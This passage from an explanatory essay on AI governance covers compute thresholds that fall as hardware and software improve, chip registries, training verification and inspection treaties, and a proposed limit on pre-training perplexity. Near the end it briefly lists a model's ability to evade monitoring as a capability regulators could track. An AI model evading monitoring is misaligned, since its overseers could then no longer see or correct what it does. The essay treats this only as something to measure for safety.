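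Regulators could instead count the operations a digital chip would need to produce the same result. This would treat different devices consistently, but people would have to agree on which digital program to use for the comparison. The problem isn't urgent for training thresholds, because nobody has trained a large language model on analog or photonic hardware. It will matter sooner for rules about running models.

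A new supply chain might be as easy to monitor as the present one, at least at first. One or two companies would probably make the first chips, and regulators could register those chips from the start. Barnett thinks tracking new production is much easier than finding chips already sold, and notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature.

This reply is strongest for chips that need new materials, which would arrive slowly and come from few factories. It is weaker for the designs that could spread fastest, which are those that older factories can already make, because many companies in many countries own such factories.

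### Thresholds that fall over time

Lawmakers can lower a threshold as software improves. The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the Act's threshold when developments such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency make it necessary. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027.

Lowering the threshold keeps dangerous models covered, but makes the runs that matter harder to see. The table assumes that the threshold falls sixfold a year to match software progress, while hardware efficiency improves by 40% a year from the H100's level:

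| Years from now | Threshold, operations | Chip power for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 23 MW |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.7 MW |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 0.33 MW |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 0.04 MW |

A facility hosting a run at the threshold would look like an ordinary building after just over two years, even without a hardware breakthrough. Software accounts for 84% of the decline on a logarithmic scale.

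The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty with thresholds already this low. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. On H100s, a 90-day run at the upper threshold needs about 330 chips and 0.23 megawatts, the same power as the 100-fold example. A run of the same length at the lower threshold needs only three or four chips. Such a treaty has to rely on controlling chips, because monitors can't detect runs this small from their power use.

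Negotiators could lower these thresholds later, but not indefinitely. A single chip 100 times as fast as an H100 could complete a run of 10^22 operations in three days. Barnett thinks monitoring based on computation would probably become infeasible if one consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Another option, discussed in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), is to set the threshold in effective compute. This would adjust for better software automatically, but regulators would have to estimate how much the software had improved. Existing estimates range from threefold to 60-fold a year, so two regulators could disagree by a factor of 20 after one year.

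### Registries and verified agreements

A chip registry records who owns each AI chip and where it is. Barnett recommends adding a tamper-resistant mechanism that stops a chip from working until its location is verified. Barnett also suggests limiting direct chip purchases by small buyers, who could rent computing from large data centres instead.

A registry would still work after efficiency gains if it recorded each chip's speed, but it would have to be very accurate. The 33,000 H100s in the example are about 0.2% of the 16 million H100-equivalents in use at the end of 2025. If chips became 100 times as fast and their number stayed the same, the same run would need only 0.002% of them.

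Even a complete registry can't show what the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are training. Developers would keep a record of each run, and inspectors would use it to repeat parts of the run and check that they produce the saved snapshots. More efficient hardware would make these checks cheaper, but analog hardware would complicate them because its noise prevents the same steps from giving exactly the same weights each time.

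Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six layers of verification in 2025. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. None of the six depends on a data centre drawing a lot of power. But much of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been seriously tested, and monitoring devices designed for GPUs would need to be redesigned for photonic or analog chips.

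Agreements also depend on rivals accepting inspections. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, borrows principles from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. If states didn't trust chip monitoring, they could switch their chips off and let rival inspectors confirm it. This would work however efficient the chips were, but their owners couldn't use them.

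### Measuring capability instead

Regulators could avoid the problems of counting operations by measuring what a model can do. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* using perplexity to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

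OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on AI's intelligence, with safeguards required before each increase, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit stays at the same level of predictive skill however efficient the hardware or software becomes. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computation more efficiently.

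The main weakness of a limit on perplexity is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after the first stage of training. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports further examples that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan gave in a reply to Pachocki in December. GPT-4o and o1 predict text almost equally well, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

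Kaplan also objects that developers could make a model's perplexity look worse without making the model weaker, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also worries developers could use the delay to find better training methods.

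In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a limit. Among reasoning models with published weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the capability of the best such models overall (95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure the same would hold, especially if the limit led developers to put all their effort into later training.

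The AI Futures Project still favours limiting pre-training perplexity. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that competent auditors could catch most cheating and that developers could improve the standard over time. Its larger concern is that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, then progress very quickly if the limit ended. More efficient chips could add to this build-up, because a developer could reach the permitted perplexity with less power and use the power saved for reinforcement learning, or for a much larger training run as soon as the rules allowed it.

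Kaplan would track several measures together: a model's capabilities after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These would cover more than perplexity does, but they are harder to reduce to a single number. As with perplexity, regulators can test only the models they know about, so a government would still need chip records to find a developer that hadn't come forward.

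Inspectors could work inside companies known to be developing AI. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Among other things, they would monitor how Anthropic divides its computation between different uses, which can't be worked out from a site's power use or chip purchases, however efficient the hardware is.
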